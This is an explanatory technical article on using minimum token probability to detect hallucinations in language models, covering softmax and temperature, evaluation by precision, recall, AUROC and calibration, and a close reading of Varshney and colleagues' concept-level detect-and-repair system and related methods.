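# Minimum token probability as a hallucination detector, and why it misses confident errors

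## What a token probability measures and what a detector needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and a hallucination detector picks out the passages most likely to contain one. Minimum token probability, proposed by Varshney and colleagues in 2023, is among the simplest detectors. A model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it writes. The detector finds the lowest of these probabilities in a passage and flags the passage if it falls below a chosen threshold. This takes little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the probabilities measure how likely the words are, not whether the statement is true, so the detector can miss a false sentence in which every word was likely.

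### From logits to token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

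p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the opening "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.5. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

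The model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Suppose it picks "all". The input is now "So long and thanks for all", and in the textbook's example the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens the model has already generated. If "the" and then "fish" come next, and "fish" has a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure), the probability of "all the fish" is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.30. The minimum-probability score is the smallest of these factors, 0.44, rather than their product.

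Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one mistake can make later errors that fit it more probable. After writing a wrong surname, a model may assign high probabilities to the first name, dates and job that go with it.

The rule for picking a token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would follow "thanks for" about 8% of the time. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 10, it falls to 0.27 and the four words are almost equally likely. The same word from the same model can therefore have quite different probabilities, so a threshold chosen at one temperature does not transfer to another.

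Training determines what token probabilities estimate. In the main stage, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model receives a penalty at each position equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The penalty is small when that probability is high and large when it is low. The penalty has no term for truth, so a true statement gains probability only to the extent that the training text makes it the more likely thing to write.

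### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chatbots, it came to cover fluent statements that are factually wrong.

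An output can be supported by its source but false about the world, or true but contradicted by its source. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. A faithful summary of a mistaken news article matches its source but repeats the error. Many cases are easier to judge. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary saying the company beat it contradicts the source. Naming Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature is factually wrong, since Jon Fosse won.

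A detector may have to work in either setting, so the definition must cover both. A hallucination is generated content that reads fluently but is false or unsupported by its source. Researchers still disagree about what else counts. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) include self-contradiction, as when a model first describes the basketball commissioner Adam Silver and then calls him Stern. They also include statements that nobody can verify, though they acknowledge that others would not. Liu and colleagues would mark those statements as unknown.

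Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower definition of "hallucination" in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Under their definition, a wrong answer counts only if it expresses no doubt, so "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney" would not count. They judge confidence by phrasing, whereas a token-probability detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and an answer with no hedges can still contain a token with a probability of 0.05. For a detector based on minimum token probability, a confident error is a hallucination whose minimum is above the threshold, however it is phrased.

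The choice of definition affects a detector's measured quality because someone has to label each test output as right or wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that some researchers label outputs by exact match with a reference answer and others by equivalence of meaning, and that researchers then compare the results as if the labels were the same.

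### Uncertainty about the word, the meaning and the truth

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time, and "The capital of France is Paris" the remaining 20%. The probability of "Paris" as the first token is only 0.5, but all three answers mean the same thing, and adding up their probabilities gives that meaning a probability of 1.0. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses this kind of grouping to define a model's confidence in an answer rather than in a string of words.

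Much of the uncertainty about the next word has no bearing on error. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies two such kinds of uncertainty, one about which claim the model will make next and one about which synonym it will use. Both spread out the token probabilities and add noise to the score, because only uncertainty about the information itself matters for fact-checking.

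When a model answers the same question several times and its randomly sampled answers differ in meaning, the disagreement is a useful warning that they may be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given the same instructions each time, it sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a closely related one.

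Agreement among a model's sampled answers is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is evidence of error. In the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, and might name Sydney in ten answers out of ten, however it phrased them. It would be confident in both the word and the meaning but wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Liang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a small open model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result. Farquhar and colleagues note that their own method, which compares meanings across samples, does not help where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data repeated a common misconception.

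Whether an answer is true depends on something outside the model. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which is neither right nor wrong, and reserve "confidence" for the belief that a prediction is correct, which has to be tested against a reference. A detector built on token probabilities relies on the empirical tendency of models to spread their probabilities more when they are about to be wrong. This link between probability and correctness is much weaker in free prose than in multiple-choice questions, where the entire answer is one token and can't be phrased in different ways. Nakkiran and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, a model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, at least before later training stages.

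### Ten outputs and a threshold

Any detector of this type gives each output a score and uses a threshold to turn that score into a decision. The ten outputs below are invented and are listed from the lowest minimum-probability score to the highest. Output 10 is the sentence about Sydney. The last two columns hold artificial scores for comparison.

| Output | Status | Minimum-probability score | Score P | Score Q |
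|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallucinated | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | hallucinated | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 4 | correct | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 5 | hallucinated | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 6 | correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 7 | correct | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 8 | correct | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 9 | correct | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10 | hallucinated | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

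Four of the ten outputs are hallucinated, so the base rate of errors is 40%. With a threshold of 0.40 on the minimum-probability score, the detector flags outputs 1 to 5. Three of those five are hallucinated, which gives a precision of 60%. Recall, the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags, is three of four, or 75%. The detector misses output 10, and outputs 2 and 4 are false alarms.

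Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. At 0.20, the detector flags only outputs 1 to 3, so precision rises to 67% and recall drops to 50%. Catching output 10 requires a threshold above 0.93, but then the detector flags every output and precision falls to the base rate. A precision-recall curve plots the two measures for every possible threshold.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs when each pair holds one case of each kind. Here, a pair is one hallucinated and one correct output, and it is correctly ordered if the hallucinated one scores lower. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Output 1 scores below all six correct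 outputs, output 3 below five, output 5 below four and output 10 below none, so the AUROC is 15 out of 24, or 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. Without output 10, the Sydney sentence, the figure would be 15 out of 18, or 0.83, so a single confident error lowers the AUROC considerably.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, but AUROC does not. If each correct output were replaced with ten copies of itself, there would be four hallucinations among 64 outputs. The threshold of 0.40 would still catch three of them, but it would flag 20 correct outputs instead of two, so precision would fall from 60% to 13%. Recall and AUROC would not change.

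Some researchers conclude that AUROC misleads when errors are rare and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC measures ordering and was never meant to include misclassification costs. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also finds that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning at any base rate, but acknowledges that precision and recall may be closer to what a user cares about. For hallucination detection, this suggests using AUROC to compare scores. Before anyone relies on a detector's flags, precision and recall should also be reported at the actual threshold, on outputs with a realistic base rate of hallucinations.

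### Ranking and calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should be true. Calibration is separate from good ranking, and the two artificial scores show how much these properties can differ when each score is read as the probability that an output is correct.

Score P gives 0.49 to every hallucination and 0.51 to every correct output. Its AUROC is 1, since it orders all 24 pairs correctly, but it is badly calibrated, because none of the outputs at 0.49 is correct and all of those at 0.51 are. Score Q gives 0.60 to every output. Six in ten outputs are correct, so Q is perfectly calibrated on this set, but every pair is tied. With ties counting as half, its AUROC is 0.5. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use both constructions in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* to argue that calibration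 and ranking performance are fully independent.

Measurements on language models also show this gap between ranking and calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares the probability of a model's whole answer with semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. On one dataset, semantic entropy ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.68, but had a calibration error of 66 points against 52. Calibration error is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work on meaning-based scores for largely testing ranking and neglecting calibration.

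If a detector is used only to flag outputs, only the ranking of its scores matters. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged. Similarly, if the minimum-probability scores in the table were divided by 100 and the threshold were lowered from 0.40 to 0.004, the detector would flag the same five outputs. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as the probability that an output is correct. There is little reason to read the minimum-probability score that way, since it is the probability of one token. The 0.93 on output 10 does not estimate the probability that Sydney is the capital.

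## Computing the minimum-probability score

The minimum-probability score for a sentence can vary with choices such as which tokens to count and which model's probabilities to use.

### Which tokens count

The simplest version takes the minimum over every token in a sentence. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead takes it over the sentence's concepts, the key phrases whose correctness can be checked separately. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that Rick Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The concepts are "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida". Mahler was actually born in Austin, Texas.

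Suppose the model gave "Jupiter" a probability of 0.22, every other concept token at least 0.60, and the word "who" 0.18 (all invented figures). "Who" is improbable only because the sentence could have continued in many other ways. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions of the score flag the sentence, since the minimum is 0.18 over all tokens and 0.22 over concept tokens. If the model had confidently written "Austin, Texas" instead, the concept minimum would rise to at least 0.60 and no longer flag the sentence. The all-token minimum would stay at 0.18 and raise a false alarm.

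The all-token minimum also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because an extra token can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a 20-token sentence would have a 33% chance of being flagged, and a 100-token passage would have an 87% chance. Counting only concept tokens weakens this effect, and Varshney and colleagues found that it also made the score better at detecting hallucinated sentences.

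To pick out the concepts, Varshney and colleagues tried a named-entity extractor, which missed many important phrases, and a keyword extractor, which returned many trivial ones. They preferred to ask the language model itself for a list. With any of these methods, an error outside the chosen phrases can't lower the score. For example, if an article says that a company missed its revenue forecast and the summary says it beat the forecast, the error is in the verb "beat", which a list of names, dates and nouns would leave out.

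### Which probability to read

Varshney and colleagues define their score with the "maximum softmax probabilities", the highest probability at each position. Under greedy decoding, this is also the probability of the token the model wrote, but under sampling the two can differ. If sampling draws "your" after "So long and thanks for", the written token's probability is 0.15, while the highest probability at that position is 0.44, for "all".

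The choice between the written token's probability and the highest probability matters most when the model strongly favours one token but sampling draws another. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.02, and sampling draws "Sydney". The written token's probability of 0.02 would flag the error, while the highest probability of 0.95 would not. The written token's probability is the safer choice for sampled text.

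Either probability can be read before or after temperature is applied. Temperature can change which of two outputs looks riskier. For example, one position might have two tokens at 0.50 each, while another has a top token at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. Before temperature is applied, the second position looks slightly riskier. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which leaves the first position at 0.50 but raises the top token at the second to 0.88. The first position now looks riskier, so the choice can affect AUROC as well as the threshold.

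At a temperature of 0, which in practice means greedy decoding, every generated token would have a probability of 1 after temperature is applied, and the score would be useless. It therefore makes sense to use the probabilities before temperature, which anyone running the model can compute from the logits. A developer using a commercial service can check which probabilities it reports by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the values for the first token. If they differ, the service reports probabilities after temperature.

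### Minimum, mean or geometric mean

A concept often has several tokens, so the detector needs a way to turn their probabilities into one number. For a concept of n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn, Varshney and colleagues compare three formulas:

mean = (p1 + p2 + ... + pn) / n

geometric mean = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n)

minimum = min(p1, p2, ..., pn)

One argument for using the minimum token probability instead of the average comes from how models generate names. Suppose a model writes "Joe Biden" as the US president's name, but with low confidence. The uncertainty shows up as a low probability for "Joe", where the model could have begun a different name. After "Joe", the token "Biden" is very likely because the two so often occur together. Its high probability is therefore weak evidence that the name is right, but an average gives it as much weight as the probability of "Joe".

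The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect. In both names, the first token has a probability of 0.35 and every later token has 0.99.

| Name | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Five tokens | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the minimum flags either name. The first token has the same probability in both, but the averages rise with the number of high-probability tokens that follow. For the five-token name, the geometric mean would fall below 0.5 only if the first token's probability were about 0.03 or less. The arithmetic mean would be 0.79 even if that probability were zero. A lower threshold for short names and a higher one for long names would partly correct for length, but the minimum needs no adjustment.

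The minimum doesn't reflect doubt spread over many tokens. For example, one five-token answer might have a probability of 0.50 for every token, while another has one token at 0.45 and four at 0.99. The minimum ranks the second answer as riskier because 0.45 is lower than 0.50, even though the model had a 43% chance of writing that answer in full and only a 3% chance of writing the first. The geometric mean ranks the first answer as riskier, scoring it 0.50 and the second 0.85.

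Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the minimum token probability with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, computing both over the whole response. They used answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. By F1, which combines precision and recall, the minimum did better on two sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of open factual questions, while the geometric mean did better on both sets of arithmetic problems. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a worked calculation can go wrong at any of several steps, while a factual answer often depends on one name or date.

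### Earlier uses of the same rule

Varshney and colleagues published their method in July 2023, but the idea of judging a sentence by its least likely token was already in use. In March, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, included it among the baselines for a method that compares several sampled answers. They wrote it as the maximum negative log-probability:

Max(−log p) = the largest value of −log p among the tokens of a sentence

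The negative logarithm grows as the probability shrinks, so the largest value belongs to the least likely token. A probability of 0.35 becomes 1.05, and 0.99 becomes 0.01. Flagging a sentence when Max(−log p) is above 0.69 is the same as flagging it when the minimum probability is below 0.5. The average of −log p ranks sentences in the reverse order of the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

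Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an inaccuracy, so a random score would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 73 out of 100. Max(−log p) scored 87.5 and the average of −log p scored 83.2. The average did better on two other sentence-level tests. It scored 54.0 at finding accurate sentences, against 50.5 for the maximum and 27.0 for a random score. It scored 38.9 at finding entirely hallucinated sentences in passages that were not hallucinated throughout, against 35.9 for the maximum. For whole passages, Manakul and colleagues took the maximum within each sentence and averaged the results, so that one odd token would not determine the score of a long text. This correlated slightly better with human judgements than average −log p did (0.58 against 0.57).

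Two months later, *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) used the same rule to decide when to search for information. In its system, FLARE, a model drafts its next sentence and the system checks the probability of each token. If any token falls below a threshold, the system searches for relevant documents and the model rewrites the sentence with their help. Otherwise, the sentence stays. With a threshold of 0 the system never searches, and with a threshold of 1 it searches for every sentence.

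FLARE also uses the low-probability tokens to form its search query. If a draft wrongly says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for that sentence may return misleading pages. FLARE can instead remove the low-probability words from the query, or search for which university Biden attended.

On a set of questions that require combining two facts, the model gave the exact answer 28% of the time without retrieval, 39% with a single search at the start and 51% with FLARE. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, accuracy on these questions stopped improving once the system ran a search for more than about 60% of sentences. Accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fell once it did so for more than 50%. They found that running a search for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well.

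Flagging that many sentences would tire a human reader, but in FLARE a false alarm usually leads only to an extra search. The results measure the quality of the final answers, not how many of the flagged sentences were wrong. FLARE also brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions. Some later systems don't use the trigger. *Evolve* (2026), a design for small language models, retrieves its material before generation begins.

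Varshney and colleagues also search for evidence after a low score, but they do it for individual concepts and add a validation step. The model uses the retrieved text to answer a question about the doubtful concept, and rewrites the sentence only if the answer contradicts it.

### Probabilities from a second model

A second model can supply the probabilities instead of the model that wrote the text. It takes the prompt and the finished text and computes the probability of each token in the text given everything before it. One pass is enough because the second model doesn't generate anything. However, it may split words into different tokens, and its scores need their own threshold.

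Scoring the text with a second model is useful when the writing model's probabilities are unavailable. It might also catch some confident errors. For example, if the first model gives "Sydney" a high probability as the capital of Australia, the second may give it a low probability and Canberra, the correct answer, a high one. But the second model can make the same error, and it can also give a true sentence a low probability merely because the wording differs from what it would generate.

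In the earliest results, Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, and Max(−log p) fell from 87.5 to 74.0, barely above the random score of 73. Across whole passages, its correlation with human judgements of inaccuracy was −0.23, so the passages it rated as riskier tended to be more accurate. They suggest that models generate text in different styles, so one model can assign low probability even to common words in another's text. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, worked better, with the highest entropy in each sentence scoring 80.9.

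Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, blamed the way of scoring rather than the use of a second model. They returned to the same GPT-3 passages with 22 different scoring models. Their score is an average and not a minimum. For each token it adds the negative log-probability to a measure of entropy, and with LLaMA-30B this alone reached 82.1. They then made four changes:

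- Averaging only over names, dates and other nouns raised the result to 83.0.
- Passing on part of the score of earlier doubtful words to later words that depend on them raised it to 86.7.
- Labelling each name or date with its type raised it to 88.9. After "born in", for instance, a correct year no longer has to compete with all the places that could follow.
- Correcting for how rare each token is raised it to 89.8.

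The final figure is slightly above the 87.5 that Max(−log p) gave with GPT-3's own probabilities. A second model can therefore match GPT-3 here, but most of the gain came from corrections that a plain minimum doesn't include.

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, combined the minimum with three other numbers: the mean token probability, the largest probability gap between the second model's preferred token and the one in the text, and the smallest probability gap between its most and least likely tokens at any position. They trained two simple classifiers on these four features, using seven scoring models that ranged from the small GPT-2 to models of about seven billion parameters.

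Quevedo and colleagues trained their classifiers on 10% of the examples in HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct outputs with hallucinated ones, and tested them on the rest. The better classifier reached 98% accuracy on summaries and 95% on question answering, but only 66% on dialogue. The two high figures are doubtful evidence of hallucination detection, because accuracy was as high as 99% on summaries and 96% on question answering even when the scoring model saw only the output, without the article or question it was based on. Without that source, the classifiers couldn't have been checking the output against it. They may have picked up a pattern left by the way the benchmark's examples were generated, as Quevedo and colleagues suspect.

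Their results on a second benchmark, which consists of human-labelled sentences written by six open models, are more informative. For sentences written by GPT-J, GPT-J's own probabilities gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81, while Llama 2 Chat's gave 0.86. For sentences written by OPT, OPT's own probabilities worked best. On a third set, of plain true and false statements, the method did worse than an existing baseline.

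All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current open model would score text from a current closed one.

### Which services return token probabilities

In 2023, developers could usually request token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each written token, along with those of up to five likely alternatives. Raising e to the power of a log-probability gives the probability, so −1.05 becomes 0.35. Computing the minimum requires only the written tokens' probabilities. Entropy requires the probabilities of every possible token, so Manakul and colleagues had to approximate it for GPT-3 from the top five.

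By late 2026, some leading models no longer offered token log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperatures. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't mention log-probabilities. The restriction began earlier, with models that reason at length before they answer. A user on OpenAI's developer forum quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

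Some models let developers switch reasoning off. A user who did so reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models then returned log-probabilities, but that the list was empty when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* says that the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also accept a reasoning effort of "none". They may not return log-probabilities, though. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, so developers should send a test request before building a detector on one of them.

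Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025) presented them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to build more reliable applications. Users have since reported uneven support. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user reported that logprobs had stopped working that day on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and another said that they had then failed on Gemini 2.5 too. A later post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. Google's documentation is not the source of these reports, but they show that a detector can stop working because the provider changes its service.

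Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem because whoever runs the model can read its logits directly. For a closed model that doesn't provide log-probabilities, one option is to score its text with an open model, though this has the weaknesses described above. Varshney and colleagues suggest skipping the score and sending every concept, or as many as time and budget allow, to the validation step.

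## What Varshney and colleagues built and found

Varshney and colleagues use the minimum-probability score only to choose which concepts to check by web search. Their best-known figures measure the search or the whole system, so they are weak evidence of how well the score detects hallucinations by itself.

### From draft sentence to repaired sentence

The system handles an article one sentence at a time. In the Rick Mahler example, the model drafts a sentence that puts the pitcher's birth in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The system then takes these steps:

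1. **Extract the concepts.** The model lists the sentence's four key phrases.
2. **Score them.** "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida" score low enough to need checking, but "Major League Baseball" and "pitcher" do not.
3. **Write questions.** The model turns each uncertain concept into a yes/no question, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
4. **Search.** The system looks for relevant pages with Microsoft's Bing search engine.
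5. **Answer.** The model answers each question with the search results in its prompt. It confirms the year and rejects the place.
6. **Repair.** The model rewrites the sentence to fit the search results, replacing Jupiter with Austin, Texas.
7. **Continue.** The system adds the repaired sentence to the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

Mahler died in Jupiter, so the false sentence named a place that does belong in his biography.

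Apart from the search, the same language model does all the writing and checking, following short instructions. Varshney's doctoral dissertation, *Addressing Efficiency and Reliability Challenges in Natural Language Processing* (2024), reports a test of the extraction step on 50 random sentences. The model listed 155 concepts and missed only two.

The system checks concepts separately because one sentence can make several claims. For example, the model wrote that Steven Threet was a three-year starter at the University of Michigan and led its team to a championship in 2008. A single search might not return evidence on both points. In the experiments, the system checked the lowest-scoring concept first and began the repair as soon as one failed the check. This saves searches but leaves the sentence's remaining uncertain concepts unchecked.

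Repairing each sentence before the model writes the next can also change the rest of the article. In Varshney's example, the model introduced Twila Shively, who played in the All-American Girls Professional Baseball League from 1945 to 1950, as a renowned sculptor and went on to describe her sculptures. When the system repaired the article only after the model had finished it, the first sentence correctly called her a baseball player, but the second only added that she was known for playing baseball. When the system repaired each sentence as the model wrote, the article went on to cover her birth in Decatur, Illinois, and her early years in softball.

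Later researchers have kept the idea of intervening during generation but made the web search optional. When a detector flags a segment as hallucinated, Li, Bhat and colleagues (2026) have the model regenerate it until the detector no longer flags it. Their method can use any detector, and the one they chose uses semantic uncertainty instead of token probabilities.

### Test articles and labels

For the main experiment, Varshney and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, to write articles on 150 topics. They set the temperature to 0 and kept the first five sentences of each article. The resulting 750 sentences averaged about 19 words and three concepts each. According to a notice in the developer-forum thread *PSA*, OpenAI scheduled the model's shutdown for 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now repeat the experiment exactly.

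The topics included athletes, bands, political parties, films and historical events. Varshney and colleagues chose them from among the longest Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure subjects. The model may behave differently on people and events that few sources mention.

The researchers labelled every sentence themselves after searching the web for evidence. When they found nothing to support or contradict a sentence, they counted it as hallucinated. They also labelled each concept, because most of the concepts in a false sentence can be correct, as in the Mahler example.

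By these labels, 47.5% of the sentences were hallucinated. Varshney and colleagues don't state the share for concepts, but the precision and recall they report imply about 33%.

Two other people labelled 50 of the sentences as a check. Their agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.84 and 0.92, so the labels appear reliable. However, the researchers used web searches to label the sentences and the system used web searches to check them, so a false claim that many websites repeat could pass as correct both times.

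### How well the score works by itself

On average, correct concepts scored about 0.15 higher than hallucinated ones. This supports using the score as a warning, but a difference between averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. If correct concepts averaged 0.85 and hallucinated ones 0.70 (invented figures), a hallucinated concept with the average score would still pass a threshold of 0.55.

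The precision-recall curves for whole sentences are more informative. Taking the minimum over concept tokens gave an area under the curve of 0.623, and taking it over all tokens gave 0.568. Guessing would give an area equal to the base rate, or about 0.475. The concept version therefore covers 28% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score of 1:

(0.623 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.28

The all-token version covers 18%. Both versions beat guessing, but neither separates true sentences from false ones well. An area of 0.623 means precision averaged about 62% across all levels of recall.

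The all-token minimum looked stronger in the earlier test by Manakul and colleagues on GPT-3's Wikipedia-style passages, where it covered 54% of the distance. The comparison is rough, because the two teams labelled their sentences differently and their base rates were very different. But it suggests that a result from one set of texts may not hold for another, even a similar one.

Varshney and colleagues also plot the percentage of hallucinated items against the score, and it falls as the score rises. They don't state whether each point covers only the items near that score or all items up to it. In the second case, the right-hand end of the graph includes every item, so it must equal the base rate.

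The axis ranges suggest that the graph is cumulative. They run from 45% to 80% for sentences and from 30% to 70% for concepts, each starting just below its base rate. If each point covered only the items near one score, the average of the points, weighted by the number of items at each, would equal the base rate. Since almost the whole range lies above the base rate, nearly all the items would have to be at the very bottom of the curve.

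A cumulative graph would not show how often confident items are wrong. For the ten invented outputs in the earlier table, it would end at the base rate of 40%, although only one of the five outputs scoring above 0.40 was hallucinated. If the graph is not cumulative, the score is a worse detector, because more than 40% of even the highest-scoring sentences would be hallucinated.

### What the 88% recall measures

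Varshney and colleagues report in their abstract that the detection technique has a recall of about 88%, but they ran this test without the probability score. The system checked every concept by web search, whatever its probability. Because the abstract describes using token probabilities to find doubtful concepts before it reports the recall, readers could mistake the figure for the recall of the score, or of the score and the search together.

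They compared web search with self-inquiry, in which the model answers the validation question from memory. They counted a sentence as flagged if any of its concepts failed the check.

| Items and method | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, web search | 33% | 58% | 88% | 32% |
| Concepts, self-inquiry | 33% | 48% | 46% | 25% |
| Sentences, web search | 47.5% | 62% | 86% | 48% |
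| Sentences, self-inquiry | 47.5% | 60% | 64% | 39% |

The 88% applies to concepts, and the figure for sentences is 86%. Both come with many false alarms. Web search flagged about 66% of all sentences, including nearly half of the correct ones, because a single wrongly rejected concept gets a whole sentence flagged. Self-inquiry missed more than half of the hallucinated concepts, so asking this model to check its own claims from memory was a poor substitute for outside evidence.

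Adding the score as a filter can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, because the search never examines concepts that score above the threshold. If 60% of hallucinated concepts fell below the threshold (an invented figure) and the search caught 88% of those, the combined recall would be 0.60 × 0.88, or about 53%.

Varshney and colleagues plot recall for thresholds from 0.2 to 1. At a threshold of 1 the system checks practically every concept, so the 88% recall for concepts and 86% for sentences are upper limits. Web search did better than self-inquiry at every threshold. The full system used a threshold of 0.55, which Varshney gives in his dissertation but which is missing from the original paper. Neither work includes a figure for recall at that threshold.

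### Repairs and the full system

Varshney and colleagues tested the repair step on sentences that the web search had flagged as hallucinated. The model repaired 57.6% of those that really were hallucinated. It also rewrote correct sentences that the search had flagged by mistake, making about 3% of them false. The abstract's statement that repairs introduce no new hallucinations is therefore slightly too strong.

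Many failed repairs corrected one error and left another. The model wrote that Matthew Aylmer, an admiral, joined the Royal Navy in 1790 and served in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. The repair corrected the year to 1678 but still had him serving in those wars, which began more than a century later. This may happen partly because the repair starts at the first failed concept, when the model has search results about only some of the sentence's claims.

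In another case, the model had described Harry S. Kennedy as the 35th US president. The repair changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but no longer about the article's subject.

With all the steps running together, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%, or from about 356 of the 750 sentences to 109. Every category of error that Varshney and colleagues counted became less common, including wrong dates, wrong numbers and claims without evidence. After repairs, 90% of first sentences were correct. For the second through fifth sentences, the share ranged from 83% to 87%, with no steady decline.

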